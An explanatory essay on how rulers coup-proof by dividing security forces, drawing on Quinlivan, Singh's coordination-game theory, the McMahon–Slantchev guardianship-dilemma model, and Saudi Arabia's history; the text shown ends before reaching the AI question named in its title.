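# Coup-proofing and counterbalancing: how rulers divide their security forces, and what AI forces would change

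## What coup-proofing is and the devices rulers use

Coup-proofing is everything a ruler does to make a coup less likely, or less likely to succeed. Some rulers raise a second army to protect them from the first. Others move their generals every year or two, fill the officer corps with relatives, or pay the military well. Counterbalancing is the form of coup-proofing in which a ruler uses armed forces outside the regular military's command, called counterweights, to check the military. The political scientist De Bruin (2021), who compiled records on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, lists presidential guards and militarized police among these forces.

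### What counts as a coup

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other state elites to remove the sitting ruler. This is essentially the definition Powell and Thyne use in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They needed to be strict because they were merging fourteen earlier lists of coups that included other kinds of events. They checked 1,259 doubtful entries and discarded roughly 800, including street protests, guerrilla offensives and events they could not confirm had happened.

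Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup attempt only if it targets the ruler. When some Nepalese police revolted against their officers over bad food rations, nobody challenged the prime minister, so they class the event as a mutiny. The attackers must also come from inside the state, which excludes rebellions, civil wars and invasions such as the one in which Tanzania's army drove out Idi Amin in 1979. The attempt must be illegal, so it did not count when a Thai general advised his prime minister to resign in 2008. It must also be overt. Plots and rumours do not count, partly because governments invent them to justify arrests. This rule is sensible, but it makes coup-proofing harder to study because plots that the ruler's spies stop early never enter the record. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet plotters of 1991, who held it for three,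 failed.

In a self-coup, a ruler already in office seizes powers that the constitution withholds. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their list of coups because nobody in them tries to unseat the ruler. De Bruin also excludes self-coups from her book, though she adds that Donald Trump's efforts to remain in power showed her the limits of such academic distinctions. Soldiers disobey in a coup, but Grewal (2024) points out in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* that the danger in a self-coup is a military that obeys a civilian leader too readily. A ruler can therefore coup-proof an army thoroughly without making the country any safer from a self-coup.

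### Why a few units can be enough

Luttwak (1968), in *Coup d'État*, a study written as a manual for plotters, defined a coup as the infiltration of a "small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to remove the government's control of the rest. Clerks, police and soldiers act on an order because it comes through the usual channel from the right level, and many will keep doing so when somebody new takes over at the top. Plotters can therefore succeed without defeating the army if they have a few units that can reach the key buildings quickly and everybody else does nothing for a while.

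Some commanders stay out of a coup until they see who is winning. Others would fight for the government but need time to gather their troops and get them to the capital. If the plotters move quickly, both groups stay out of the fight. Delay endangers the plotters because it exposes their politics, gives opponents a reason to act, and lets one act of resistance encourage the next. Luttwak adds that coups rarely succeed if the plotters have to use their guns much. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, reaches a similar view from a formal model in which a group's weight in a coup comes from its arms, command and proximity, and extra numbers add nothing.

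A coup also needs a capital with enough power to be worth seizing. Luttwak remarks that a coup in Washington in 1800 would have captured very little, because the states still held most of the power, and one in the Congolese capital in the early 1960s would have won only a small fraction of the country. In Britain, plotters could perhaps take over the government, but officials and the public would not accept them for long. Coup-proofing is a concern mainly where rulers can't rely on either dispersed power or public resistance to protect them. In such countries, the size of the loyal part of the army is a poor guide to the ruler's safety. One battalion beside the palace that is sure to fight can stop a coup, while a loyal division two days' drive away may arrive after a new government has taken command.

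### Quinlivan's list

The classic statement of how rulers go about this is that of Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria by an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He found five policies common to the three:

1. using family, ethnic and religious loyalties to fill the posts that matter most in a coup, with looser standards of loyalty for the regime as a whole;
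2. creating an armed force parallel to the regular military;
3. setting up several internal security agencies with overlapping jurisdiction, which watch the military and one another and have separate lines to the leadership;
4. encouraging technical skill, or "expertness", in the regular military;
5. finding the money for all this.

Quinlivan took the list from Donald Horowitz, a scholar of ethnic conflict, who had noticed that colonial powers followed many of the same principles when they recruited local troops.

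Quinlivan argues that skilled officers can make a coup less likely, though a nervous ruler might be expected to prefer incompetent ones. A trained officer knows how much force an operation takes and, if a parallel army may have to be beaten, will want several times its strength before moving. That means recruiting more units, holding more conversations and writing more detailed plans, each of which gives the security services another chance to discover the plot. Amateurs might go ahead with a smaller force. This is a clever argument about how officers think, but Quinlivan offers no case of a plot that skilled officers dropped for this reason.

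The list is also weak as evidence, because Quinlivan chose three regimes that had lasted and then described what they had in common. De Bruin argues that earlier work on counterbalancing has the same general problem, since a study that looks mainly at rulers who divided their forces and survived cannot easily show that they survived because of the division. The list has held up well as a catalogue of what rulers do, though it leaves out some common devices. It also mixes policies that make a coup harder to carry out, such as a parallel army, with policies that are meant to keep soldiers from wanting one, such as generous pay and the recruitment of relatives.

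In *Coup-proofing and civil war*, a review of the research, Sudduth (2016) makes a similar distinction, between reducing the military's ability to stage a coup and reducing its willingness. Sudduth uses "coup-proofing" only for reducing ability, while Quinlivan uses it for both.

### Devices that divide the forces

**Parallel forces.** A parallel force gives the ruler troops to fight coup plotters. Quinlivan says it must be strong enough and close enough to engage disloyal troops around the few places that a coup has to capture, but it need not match the regular army in size or be able to win a civil war. He adds that it should carry the same equipment as army units, so that officers take it into account in their plans, and report to the ruler by some route other than the defence ministry. Its soldiers must also believe that they can face the army. Because its job is to stop troops from moving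 on the capital, it is nearly always a ground force. It usually contains a smaller palace force, often under a son or nephew of the ruler. According to Luttwak, this smaller force may be given a deliberately dull name, such as the 12th Division, although the name deceives no one.

Rome's Praetorian Guard is an old example of a guard that became a threat to the rulers it protected. Augustus, the first emperor, kept only part of it in the city and eventually put two prefects in charge. Under his successor, Tiberius, Sejanus commanded the guard as sole prefect and brought its cohorts together in one camp at the edge of Rome. In AD 41, officers of the guard killed the emperor Caligula, and the guardsmen proclaimed his uncle Claudius emperor. In 193, guardsmen murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder. A force strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove that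 ruler, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma.

**Divided command.** The ruler splits authority over troops so that no officer below the ruler can order a large force to move. Plotters must then win over several commanders when one might otherwise have been enough. Secure democracies also have many separate services, so the number of services is a poor sign of divided command. Luttwak observes that democracies put their services under joint commands and press them to cooperate, while a ruler afraid of a coup allows no joint operational headquarters and discourages officers of different forces from talking at all. Even a birthday party attended by army, national guard and gendarmerie officers can lead to interrogations. Some regimes go further and cancel routine exercises or refuse to issue ammunition, according to Defence-in-Depth's *How do Military Coups Fail?* (2016).

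Under **rotation**, the ruler moves officers between posts often enough to keep them from building a personal following. A new colonel does not yet know which captains would follow an illegal order, and asking them is risky. But Sudduth notes that rotation also prevents commanders from forming the ties with their troops that they would need in a war.

**Overlapping intelligence agencies.** Plotters have to agree beforehand on their roles and rewards, and spies can overhear these discussions. Agents of the regime can even start a plot themselves to see who joins. But a spy who finds a promising conspiracy is also well placed to join it. Rulers therefore keep several agencies that do not share their work, so that a spy tempted to change sides must worry that another plotter is also a spy. By Luttwak's count, Yasser Arafat had about twelve such agencies to watch his fellow Palestinians.

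Competition also keeps the agencies working. Quinlivan points out that an army endangers the ruler by acting, but a security service can bring the ruler down merely by neglecting its work. A ruler with several agencies doing the same job is less exposed if one of them slacks off.

Luttwak uses South Korea to show what happens without this competition. In 1977, under American pressure to coordinate better against North Korean commandos, the country merged the security units of its army, navy and air force. Two years later, after President Park Chung-hee was assassinated, the general in charge of the merged command, Chun Doo-hwan, used it to take power. Luttwak is sure that this could not have happened with three competing organizations. He may be right, but South Korea still had a separate and powerful civilian intelligence agency. That agency was in no position to counter Chun because its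 director had shot Park.

### Devices that select or buy loyalty

Rulers **recruit by kin, sect or ethnicity**, giving sensitive posts to people who would expect to lose everything if the ruler fell and would struggle to win anyone else's trust. Kristen Harkness of the University of St Andrews, quoted in ADF Magazine's *Ethnic Stacking Fuels Coups* (2020), finds that many African leaders since decolonization have relied on recruiting and promoting members of their own ethnic group to control the army.

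The size of a ruler's own community limits how many troops he can recruit from it. Suppose that men aged 20 to 39 make up 13.9 percent of every community, as they did of Iraq's population when Quinlivan wrote. A group that forms a share *s* of the country can then supply at most 139 × *s* men per thousand inhabitants. The United States has slightly more than 2 police officers per thousand people, but keeping order by force, as in Northern Ireland, may take 20. Even if every man aged 20 to 39 enlisted, which is impossible, a group would have to be about 14 percent of the population to supply 20 per thousand, and a community would need more than 70,000 people to raise a single division of 10,000 soldiers. A clan can therefore fill a palace guard and the top commands, but a large army has to take in outsiders.

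**Political officers** are ruling-party officials who serve beside military commanders and report through a separate chain. They watch the commander and teach the troops that their duty is to the party. Where they must countersign orders, they also divide command. Soviet commissars are the best-known example. Defence-in-Depth describes indoctrination as a way to divide the ranks from their officers, so that soldiers may not follow a general who orders a coup.

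**Purges.** In a purge, the ruler dismisses, arrests or executes distrusted officers. Sudduth groups purges with the devices that reduce the military's ability to act, since the remaining critics may be too few to attempt a coup. But the ruler can also misjudge which officers to keep. In Capozza's model, officers who expect to be purged strike early. Selective terror protects a regime in that model, but indiscriminate terror brings it down because officers have little reason to be loyal if loyalty won't keep them safe.

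**Pay.** Salaries, housing, equipment and business privileges give officers something to lose. But Sudduth explains that a well-supplied army is also better able to stage a coup. If the ruler cuts its benefits, or officers wrongly suspect that a cut is coming, they may seize power to protect what they have. Corruption adds to the risk. In the preface to the 2016 edition of his book, Luttwak calls his earlier neglect of corruption a major omission, because the chance to loot a state makes seizing power worth so much more than a general's salary.

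### Forces that look separate

In practice rulers mix all these devices, so people confuse dividing forces with securing their loyalty. A typical presidential guard has its own chain of command, officers from the ruler's clan, and better pay than the army. If it stays loyal in a crisis, an observer cannot tell which of the three was responsible. If its special loyalty disappeared, the guard would still be an obstacle to regular army officers if they could not command it and hardly knew its members, but not if it differed from the army only in its officers' clan.

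A ruler who divides the security forces wants their decisions to be decorrelated, meaning that one unit's decision to act or refuse does little to predict what the others will do. Suppose two alarm clocks each fail on one morning in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both will fail together on about one morning in ten thousand. But if they share a socket, a power cut will stop both. This is a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail at once from a shared cause. A third clock would help in a power cut only if it had its own power source, such as a battery.

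Divided security forces can still fail a ruler together if they all depend on the same thing, such as a clan that falls out with the palace, a treasury that stops paying everybody in the same month, or one general to whom all the supposedly rival services report. Suppose a coup needs five units to join in or stand aside, and each has a one-in-five chance of doing so. All five will go along about once in three thousand tries if they decide independently, but once in five if they all follow the same lead. Selecting for loyalty can thus work against division. When a ruler draws the guard, the army's senior officers and the heads of intelligence from one family network, each may be more reliable in ordinary times, but a quarrel within the family can turn them all against the ruler at once.

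## Formal theory on why divided forces fail to act together

Units can also move together because their commanders are watching one another. When a coup begins, most officers are not part of the plot. They have a few hours to pick a side, and their choice depends heavily on what they expect the others to do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of coups on this in *Seizing Power* (2014). He used a list of coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, he also reconstructed seven attempts in Ghana from hundreds of hours of interviews.

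### The coup as a coordination game

Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, which a definition quoted by Good Authority describes as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". He contrasts this with the views of writers who treat a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, and of others who treat it as a sort of election, which goes to the side with more support.

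Officers have this incentive because they want to avoid fighting each other. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that their main concern in choosing a side is to avoid a civil war. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* identifies the game in his book as the "battle of the sexes", in which a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go.

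In an example with invented payoffs, Colonel A prefers the government and Colonel B prefers the plotters. If both back the government, A gets 2 and B gets 1. If both back the coup, A gets 1 and B gets 2. If they split, their troops shoot at each other and both get 0. Whichever side they are both on, neither gains by switching alone. So we cannot predict the coup's outcome from their preferences.

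The colonels' expectations of each other can decide the outcome. Let *p* be the chance, in A's estimate, that B will join the coup. Joining is then worth *p* to A, and backing the government is worth 2 × (1 − *p*). A therefore joins if *p* is above two-thirds, despite disliking the coup. B joins if A seems more than one-third likely to do so. If each thinks the other is 80 percent likely to join, both join and the coup succeeds. If each puts the chance at 20 percent, both stay with the government, even though their forces are the same in both cases. Firepower still matters, but mostly because it affects whom people expect to win.

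This explains why plotters head for the radio station. A broadcast reaches all the officers at once, and each of them knows that the others have heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and private phone calls do not produce it. Singh argues that plotters waste airtime when they explain their grievances, because officers need to hear that the coup has already won. He calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook explains as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined the coup. The phrase "the military has taken power" is part of the bluff, since a coup is usually one faction of the military against another, as Singh points out in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*. He adds that early claims of control are meant to create self-fulfilling expectations.

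Singh's interviews support the theory fairly directly. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. They said they wanted to be on the winning side, partly for their own sake and partly for their soldiers'. That would also explain why coups kill so few people, since an officer who thinks the cause is lost will not risk his men's lives for it. But the officers spoke to Singh well after the events, and it is safer to tell an interviewer that you expected a side to win than that you agreed with it.

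The Soviet coup of August 1991 is the strongest evidence for Singh's argument, because the stronger side lost. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance. Yeltsin's camp persuaded the public, the army and the plotters that the coup had no support and that soldiers were deserting it. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they called off the attack on the parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

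Other cases fit Singh's theory less well. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a national television station and announced that they were in charge, which is roughly what his theory implies they should do. President Erdoğan replied through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that no plotter in a modern country can hope to control what everybody hears. Beth Rabinowitz, who reviewed the book for The Strategy Bridge, points to a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana. Singh counts it in favour of his theory, but the plotters controlled the messages going out, and mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them anyway.

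Orbach also disputes Singh's claim that ideology hardly matters. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers killed several political and military leaders and occupied much of the city centre. Some undecided commanders were beginning to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and no senior officer could keep supporting it. In Germany in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive, so the conspirators lost their support when news spread that he had survived their bomb.

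These cases weaken Singh's conclusions more than they weaken the coordination game itself. The emperor's order worked partly because every officer knew that every other officer would regard it as final. The game can accommodate an ideology that shapes expectations in this way, but it is then consistent with almost any outcome. Nobody records what officers expected on the morning of a coup, so after a success one can always say that the plotters managed expectations well. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, makes the related complaint that officers in a country where bloodless coups are routine are in a different position from those in a country like Chile in 1973, where a coup broke with everything that people thought legitimate. The payoffs have to come from knowledge of the country because the theory does not supply them.

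Expectations can also last from one crisis to the next. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models many officers who each want to rebel only if others do. Once a regime has survived one attempt, they all know it is fairly strong. They may then refrain from a coup however unhappy they become, because each expects the others not to rebel. A long-lived regime could therefore look well designed when it is only lucky, since a ruler who survived the first coup by accident would be as well protected afterwards as one whose guards had defeated it.

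### Two ways a counterweight could stop a coup

In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, Emily VanMeter sets out two ways that De Bruin says counterbalancing might work.

One explanation is that division stops plotters from coordinating. Army generals meet all the time without raising suspicion, but the heads of an army and a presidential guard rarely meet. Plotters in the army therefore can't sound out the guard in advance, and may have to announce the coup and hope the guard goes along. In a unified force, they could settle everything beforehand, and De Bruin notes that such a coup may not need any visible troop movements.

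Members of the counterweight also have a reason to resist. Suppose the plotters promise the guard that it will keep its barracks, pay and privileges. Once in power, they no longer need its help, and it is still an armed force that the old ruler might call on, so they have strong reason to break it up. The guard can foresee this and has little reason to believe the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the plotters would gain from binding themselves to the promise but have no way to do so.

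In the example of the two colonels, keeping the forces apart makes it harder for either colonel to raise the other's estimate of *p*, while the commitment problem changes the payoffs. Suppose Colonel A now commands the guard, and a successful coup is worth only 0.2 to A instead of 1 because the new rulers will probably disband the guard. A then needs to be 91 percent sure that B will join, up from 67 percent. If a successful coup is worth nothing to A, no broadcast can give A a reason to join.

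A's reluctance also affects Colonel B, who wants the coup to succeed but doesn't want to fight the guard for it. B will stay with the government if A seems more than two-thirds likely to resist. A counterweight can therefore stop a coup without fighting, provided that army officers expect it to fight. A secret counterweight would have to fight, because officers wouldn't know to expect resistance from it.

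The commitment problem may not deter A from joining a coup, though, if resisting is dangerous. Suppose that A's payoff when the coup succeeds is 0 if it joined and −1 if it resisted, because it goes to prison. Then A joins if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to join, as in the original game. A small guard that doubts it can defeat a coup will therefore again base its choice on who it expects to win. This is why it matters, as Quinlivan says, that the soldiers of a parallel force believe they can face the army.

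Loyal units have to coordinate too. Tyson and Smith (2016), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, model two groups, opponents who may attack a regime and adherents who may defend it. Each group's willingness to act depends on how many of its own members act and on what the other group does. A presidential guard may hold back if it expects the gendarmerie to stay in barracks. So a ruler who stops commanders from talking to each other also makes it harder for the loyal ones to organize a defence.

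In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) finds that the reason to resist a coup explains more of the effect of counterbalancing than barriers to coordination do.

### McMahon and Slantchev on the guardianship dilemma

A guard strong enough to resist plotters may also be strong enough to replace the ruler, so a counterweight recreates the guardianship dilemma on a smaller scale. Scholars usually describe the dilemma in terms of the army as a whole. A ruler who faces a greater outside threat needs a stronger army, but a stronger army is also more dangerous to the ruler.

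McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, think this argument overlooks that a general who takes over the government must also face its enemies. When soldiers overthrew Mali's president in March 2012, they had to deal with the Tuareg rebellion he had been fighting. An officer who expects to lose the war may not want to seize power.

Their model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler first chooses the general's competence and social group, and how many troops and weapons the general gets. The general then stages a coup or stays loyal. Finally an outside threat arrives, foreign or domestic, and whoever is in charge has to defeat it.

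The general's strength, *S*, is competence multiplied by resources. Against an opponent of strength *X*, the general wins with probability *S*/(*S* + *X*). The ruler's own defences against a coup have a strength of 1, and the outside threat has a strength of *T*. Holding power is worth 1. Serving under the present ruler is worth *b*, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for members of privileged groups. Defeat is worth 0, and attempting a coup costs *c*. The general's expected payoffs are therefore:

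- for loyalty, *b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*)
- for a coup, *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) − *c*

A loyal general has to win once, against the outside threat. A disloyal one has to win twice and pay *c* as well. As *T* grows, the prizes on both lines shrink towards nothing because the general is less likely to live to enjoy them, but *c* stays the same. Beyond some point the coup is no longer worth it. Rearranging the two lines shows that the general stays loyal when

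*T* ≥ (*S*/*c*) × [*S*/(*S* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

The ruler wants to survive and has to pay for the general's resources. If both players know the size of the threat, the ruler can work out how strong the general can safely be and never exceeds that limit. Coups therefore do not happen in this version of the model, whether the threat is large or small, but the ruler sometimes has to keep the army weaker than the threat requires.

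Coups return when only the general knows how serious the threat is. McMahon and Slantchev find it plausible that the general would know more than the ruler, because assessing enemies is part of a military's job. The values they use for their graphs illustrate what can go wrong: the general is 16 times as competent as the ruler, *b* is 0.25, *c* is 0.30, and the threat has a strength of either 1 or 4.

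Against the large threat, the ruler does best with a general of strength 4. That general stays loyal, because loyalty is worth 0.125 to the general and a coup 0.10. Against the small threat, the ruler would prefer a general of strength 3, but that general would stage a coup, because a coup is worth 0.26 and loyalty 0.19. The ruler therefore has to cut the general's strength to about 2.2. The table shows the ruler's chance of surviving when the guess about the threat is right and when it is wrong.

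| | Threat is really small | Threat is really large |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler arms the general for a small threat | No coup; ruler survives 69% of the time | No coup; ruler survives 35% of the time |
| Ruler arms the general for a large threat | Coup; ruler survives 4% of the time | No coup; ruler survives 50% of the time |

Overestimating the danger is a much worse mistake than underestimating it, because the ruler has then built an army for a serious war that the general knows isn't coming. McMahon and Slantchev find that a ruler who thinks a large threat is likely will usually arm the general a little less than that threat requires, to hedge against this mistake.

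If McMahon and Slantchev are right, coups should be most common in long periods of peace, when nobody can test claims about enemies, and rarest in long wars, when the course of the fighting is plain to see. They cite studies that find fewer coups during wars and crises, but other explanations fit those studies just as well. For example, soldiers at the front have fewer chances to seize the capital. The model depends on how far the ruler and the general disagree about the threat, which nobody has measured directly.

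They also reject the loyalty-competence trade-off. In their model the ruler always appoints the most competent general available and controls the danger by limiting the general's resources. This result follows from the model's assumptions. The general's behaviour depends only on strength, which is competence multiplied by resources, and the ruler prefers competence because he pays for resources but gets competence free. Real rulers may not be able to adjust a general's strength so neatly, because they can cut a budget but can't easily take back what an officer has learned or the reputation he has won.

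Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin defined competence differently in 2011 and reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, a competent minister is better at noticing when the enemy is weak, and so at judging when betrayal is worthwhile. A ruler may therefore prefer a less competent one. McMahon and Slantchev object that a minister who is bad at defeating enemies is also a poor choice. Much of the disagreement is over whether skill at fighting or skill at judging the situation makes a subordinate dangerous.

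McMahon and Slantchev traced 27 members of Saddam Hussein's high command from the last two years of the Iran-Iraq War. When the war ended, 11 kept their posts and 8 were promoted. Two others retired, two died, one of them in combat, and four dropped out of the record. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 76 percent of the survivors. This is evidence against the claims that he tolerated able generals only because of the war and that dictators always prefer incompetent ones. But these men had already come through the war and years of screening for political reliability, so the figures don't show how Saddam would have chosen between an able general he distrusted and a mediocre one he trusted.

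This model covers division only indirectly. McMahon and Slantchev treat the military as one general and say they are not modelling how plotters organize, so a counterweight can appear only as stronger defences or a higher *c*. If *c* rises from 0.30 to 0.40 in the example above, the ruler can safely give the general the full strength of 3 against the small threat. On this logic, a ruler who raises *c* can safely keep a stronger army, provided the coup-proofing does not harm the army's ability to fight. McMahon and Slantchev concede that keeping commanders from coordinating might well harm it.

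### Soldiers who let the ruler fall

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the general can attack the ruler or fight for him, but can't stay in barracks while someone else overthrows the ruler, as soldiers often do. Jack Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) adds this option.

Paine models a dictator and a military facing an outside movement, such as rebels or a mass uprising. The dictator chooses between a professional army, which fights better, and a personalist one, whose officers owe their careers to the ruler and have more to lose if the ruler goes. The soldiers can defend the dictator, seize power, or let the outsiders win. Their choice depends on how well they would live under the dictator, under a government of their own, and under the outsiders. Paine's main result is that a strong outside threat doesn't reliably push a dictator towards a more capable army or make the soldiers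 more loyal. Professional officers may expect to keep their careers under the next government, so they may not use their skill to defend the dictator.

If the option of standing aside is added to McMahon and Slantchev's numbers, a general may not fight for the ruler at any size of threat. This combination is an illustration and does not come from either work. Take the general of strength 4, and suppose that the outsiders would leave him a position worth 0.15 if he let them win. Against the small threat he prefers a coup, which is worth 0.34 to him. Against the large threat he stands aside, because fighting is worth only 0.125 and a coup is worth less than that. As the threat grows, he switches directly from preferring a coup to standing aside.

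If the outsiders would purge the officer corps, so that their victory is worth only 0.05 to him, he fights for the ruler against any threat between about 3.3 and 16. A strong enemy therefore produces loyalty if it is also the soldiers' enemy. A crowd that calls for elections and promises the generals their pensions doesn't give them the same reason to fight for the ruler.

The commitment problem that makes a guard resist plotters also applies to protesters. If they can't convince the guard that it will survive a change of government, it has reason to defend the ruler against them. This is one reason for rulers to recruit guards from a small, resented group.

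### What independence blocks and what it makes easier

A ruler may therefore need to keep soldiers from acting together against the palace and still have some of them act when ordered. Decorrelation affects these two needs differently.

Take an invented ruler with five equal units. Each would join a plot with a chance of 0.3, and the plot needs four of them. If the units decide independently, the chance that at least four join is

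5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.03.

If the units all follow the same lead, the danger is 30 percent. By separating them, the ruler cuts it to 3 percent without making any unit more loyal.

Now suppose the ruler orders the army to shoot protesters. Each of the five units has a 0.4 chance of obeying, and one willing unit is enough. If the units decide independently, the chance that they all refuse is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, so the ruler has about a 92 percent chance of finding a unit that will shoot. If they all make the same decision, that chance falls to 40 percent, and the protesters are safer even though each unit is just as likely to obey. Independence makes acts that need many units less likely, but it also makes it easier for a ruler to carry out acts that need only one.

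How many units each act requires matters a great deal, as the full set of results shows.

| Units needed | Plot succeeds (each joins with chance 0.3) | Order carried out (each obeys with chance 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 92% |
| 2 | 47% | 66% |
| 3 | 16% | 32% |
| 4 | 3% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Any number, if all units move as one | 30% | 40% |

If a plot needs only one or two units, division makes the ruler less safe, because plotters have five separate chances to find a traitor. This is a serious limit on the example, since a few well-placed units are often enough for a coup. The right-hand column is also limited, because putting down an uprising in several cities at once might take three units or more, and a ruler would then do better with an army that acts as one.

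Division can still help against a small plot if a single loyal unit can stop it. Suppose that one unit marches on the palace and each of the other four has a one-half chance of fighting it. The chance that at least one fights is 94 percent if they decide independently, but only 50 percent if they move as one. Division therefore helps a ruler whose separate units are each strong enough, and close enough, to delay an attack alone. It helps much less when loyal units have to combine before they can do anything, which is the difficulty that Tyson and Smith describe.

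The example also treats independence as all or nothing. Suppose instead that the units decide separately nine times out of ten, and that the tenth time something like a missed payroll moves them all together. The chance of a successful four-unit plot nearly doubles, from 3 percent to just under 6, while the chance that somebody obeys the order to shoot falls only from 92 percent to 87. Even an occasional shared influence therefore removes much of the ruler's protection against plotters but helps protesters very little.

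Singh's theory suggests that shared causes of this kind are hard to avoid, since a coup broadcast is an attempt to create one. Five commanders who have never met can hear the same broadcast and draw the same conclusion, so decisions that might normally be independent could become almost identical during a coup. Keeping officers apart does little to prevent this. A guard that expects the plotters to disband it is better protection, because its commander, unlike the army officers, has a reason to ignore the broadcast.

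Splitting up the army can also change the probabilities themselves, because officers may resent the new guard and its better equipment. If that raised each unit's chance of joining the plot from 0.3 to 0.5, the chance of getting four would be 19 percent, and the ruler would lose most of the gain from the split. If it raised each unit's chance to 0.6, the chance of getting four would be 34 percent, and the ruler would have been safer leaving the army alone.

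Plotters also choose when to strike. In Capozza's model, they act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution, so the share of coups that succeed depends on how much risk plotters will accept and very little on how well the regime is defended. Capozza uses this to explain why the share stays near one-half even as coups become much rarer. If that is right, a ruler who has divided the army well should face fewer attempts, but those attempts should succeed about as often as before.

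## Case studies from Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Syria and India

National histories record things that formal models leave out, such as which force a ruler created first, whom the ruler feared at the time, and who backed down when two forces met in the street. They can't show how often coup-proofing works, because writers tend to pick rulers who survived, as Quinlivan did with Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. An American-led invasion later removed Saddam Hussein in 2003, and rebels drove out Bashar al-Assad in 2024. Neither lost power in a coup, so in the narrow sense their coup-proofing worked, but Syria's collapse gives some reason to doubt that coup-proofing made the ruler safer overall.

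### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's parallel force is older than its regular army. In 1929 Ibn Saud, the founder of the kingdom, faced a revolt by the Ikhwan, religious fighters who had helped him conquer it. Tribes from the Nejd, the central region around Riyadh, stayed loyal, and he won. Those tribes supplied the White Army, which later became the National Guard. The regular army grew partly out of units he took over when he conquered the Hejaz, in the west, and it still recruited heavily there when Quinlivan wrote. The army and the Guard therefore came from different parts of the country, and they also had different commanders.

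In the 1970s the Saudi government moved the army to costly new military cities near the borders. It put National Guard units at Hufuf, to protect the oil installations of the Eastern Province, and at Jeddah, Riyadh and Ha'il, between the army and the capital. By 1998 the army had nine combat brigades and the Guard had eight. Air force planes often got too little fuel on training flights to fly far.

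The royal family divided these forces among its own members. Prince Abdullah, who later became king, commanded the Guard from 1962 to 2010, according to Brookings, and his son Mutaib became its first minister. Other princes held the defence and interior ministries for decades. Steinberg (2026), in *A Fourth Saudi State*, writes that a dozen or more princes made the important decisions by consensus after King Faisal died in 1975. Each main branch of the family had its own armed men, which must have made that branch's leader hard to overrule.

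It also made the Guard a possible threat to the king. The family had designed the Guard to stop plotters in the army, but Al-Monitor (2017) says it played a crucial role in 1964, when one part of the family forced King Saud to abdicate and Faisal took the throne. In 1979 the Guard did most of the fighting to retake the Grand Mosque in Mecca from religious extremists.

Mohammed bin Salman took over the separate forces one at a time. His father, the king, made him defence minister in January 2015. In June 2017 he replaced his cousin Mohammed bin Nayef, the crown prince and interior minister. Bin Salman's followers had reportedly held bin Nayef overnight without his medicine until he agreed to resign. A new agency, the Presidency of State Security, then took over the interior ministry's special forces, domestic intelligence service and counterterrorism work, and answered to the royal court.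 In July the king replaced the commander of the Royal Guard (Carnegie Endowment, 2018).

Mutaib, the minister of the National Guard, was the last potential rival with troops. By November 2017 the crown prince already controlled the army and the interior ministry's best units, so Mutaib had no obvious armed ally. The king dismissed Mutaib that month, and the crown prince had him detained along with about a dozen other princes and some 200 businessmen, officials and officers. Steinberg concludes that since then the king and his son have not had to fear a coup by a prince with his own power base.

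In March 2020 the authorities arrested Mohammed bin Nayef again, along with one of the king's brothers, reportedly for planning a coup. According to other accounts, they had only criticized the crown prince within the family. Rulers have good reason to invent plots, so the arrests are stronger evidence of whom the crown prince distrusted than of an actual plot.

The crown prince could have merged the forces once he controlled them all, but he kept the National Guard separate. Partrick (2018), in *Saudi Defense and Security Reform*, gives two likely reasons. A Guard with its own ministry would be useful if a threat came from inside the regime, and the crown prince may have been wary of provoking a privileged tribal force with some remaining loyalty to Abdullah's family. Partrick infers these motives mainly from the crown prince's choice not to absorb the Guard in November 2017, when he had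 a good opportunity. The Guard's new head was a minor royal whom the force respected as a former battalion commander, and its senior officers kept their jobs.

The Guard may no longer be much of a counterweight. Partrick (2019), in *Saudi Arabia's Elusive Defense Reform*, notes that it had no tanks and had done little better in Yemen than the army. He saw State Security becoming the crown prince's praetorian guard instead. He also notes that the commander of the joint forces bypassed the chief of staff and reported directly to Mohammed bin Salman. In November 2026, the king made the chief of staff commander of the joint forces as well, according to Arab News' *Saudi royal decree names chief of staff Fayyad Al-Ruwaili* (2026). This makes command less divided, a change a ruler may find easier to make when no other prince has an army.

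Separate forces used to protect the princes from one another and from the army, but they now protect one man, the crown prince, from his officers. He also chairs the cabinet, which the king kept in office in August 2026, according to Gulf Times' *Saudi King Orders Cabinet Reshuffle Under Crown Prince's Chairmanship* (2026). Anyone who took his place inside the palace would inherit command of all the forces at once.

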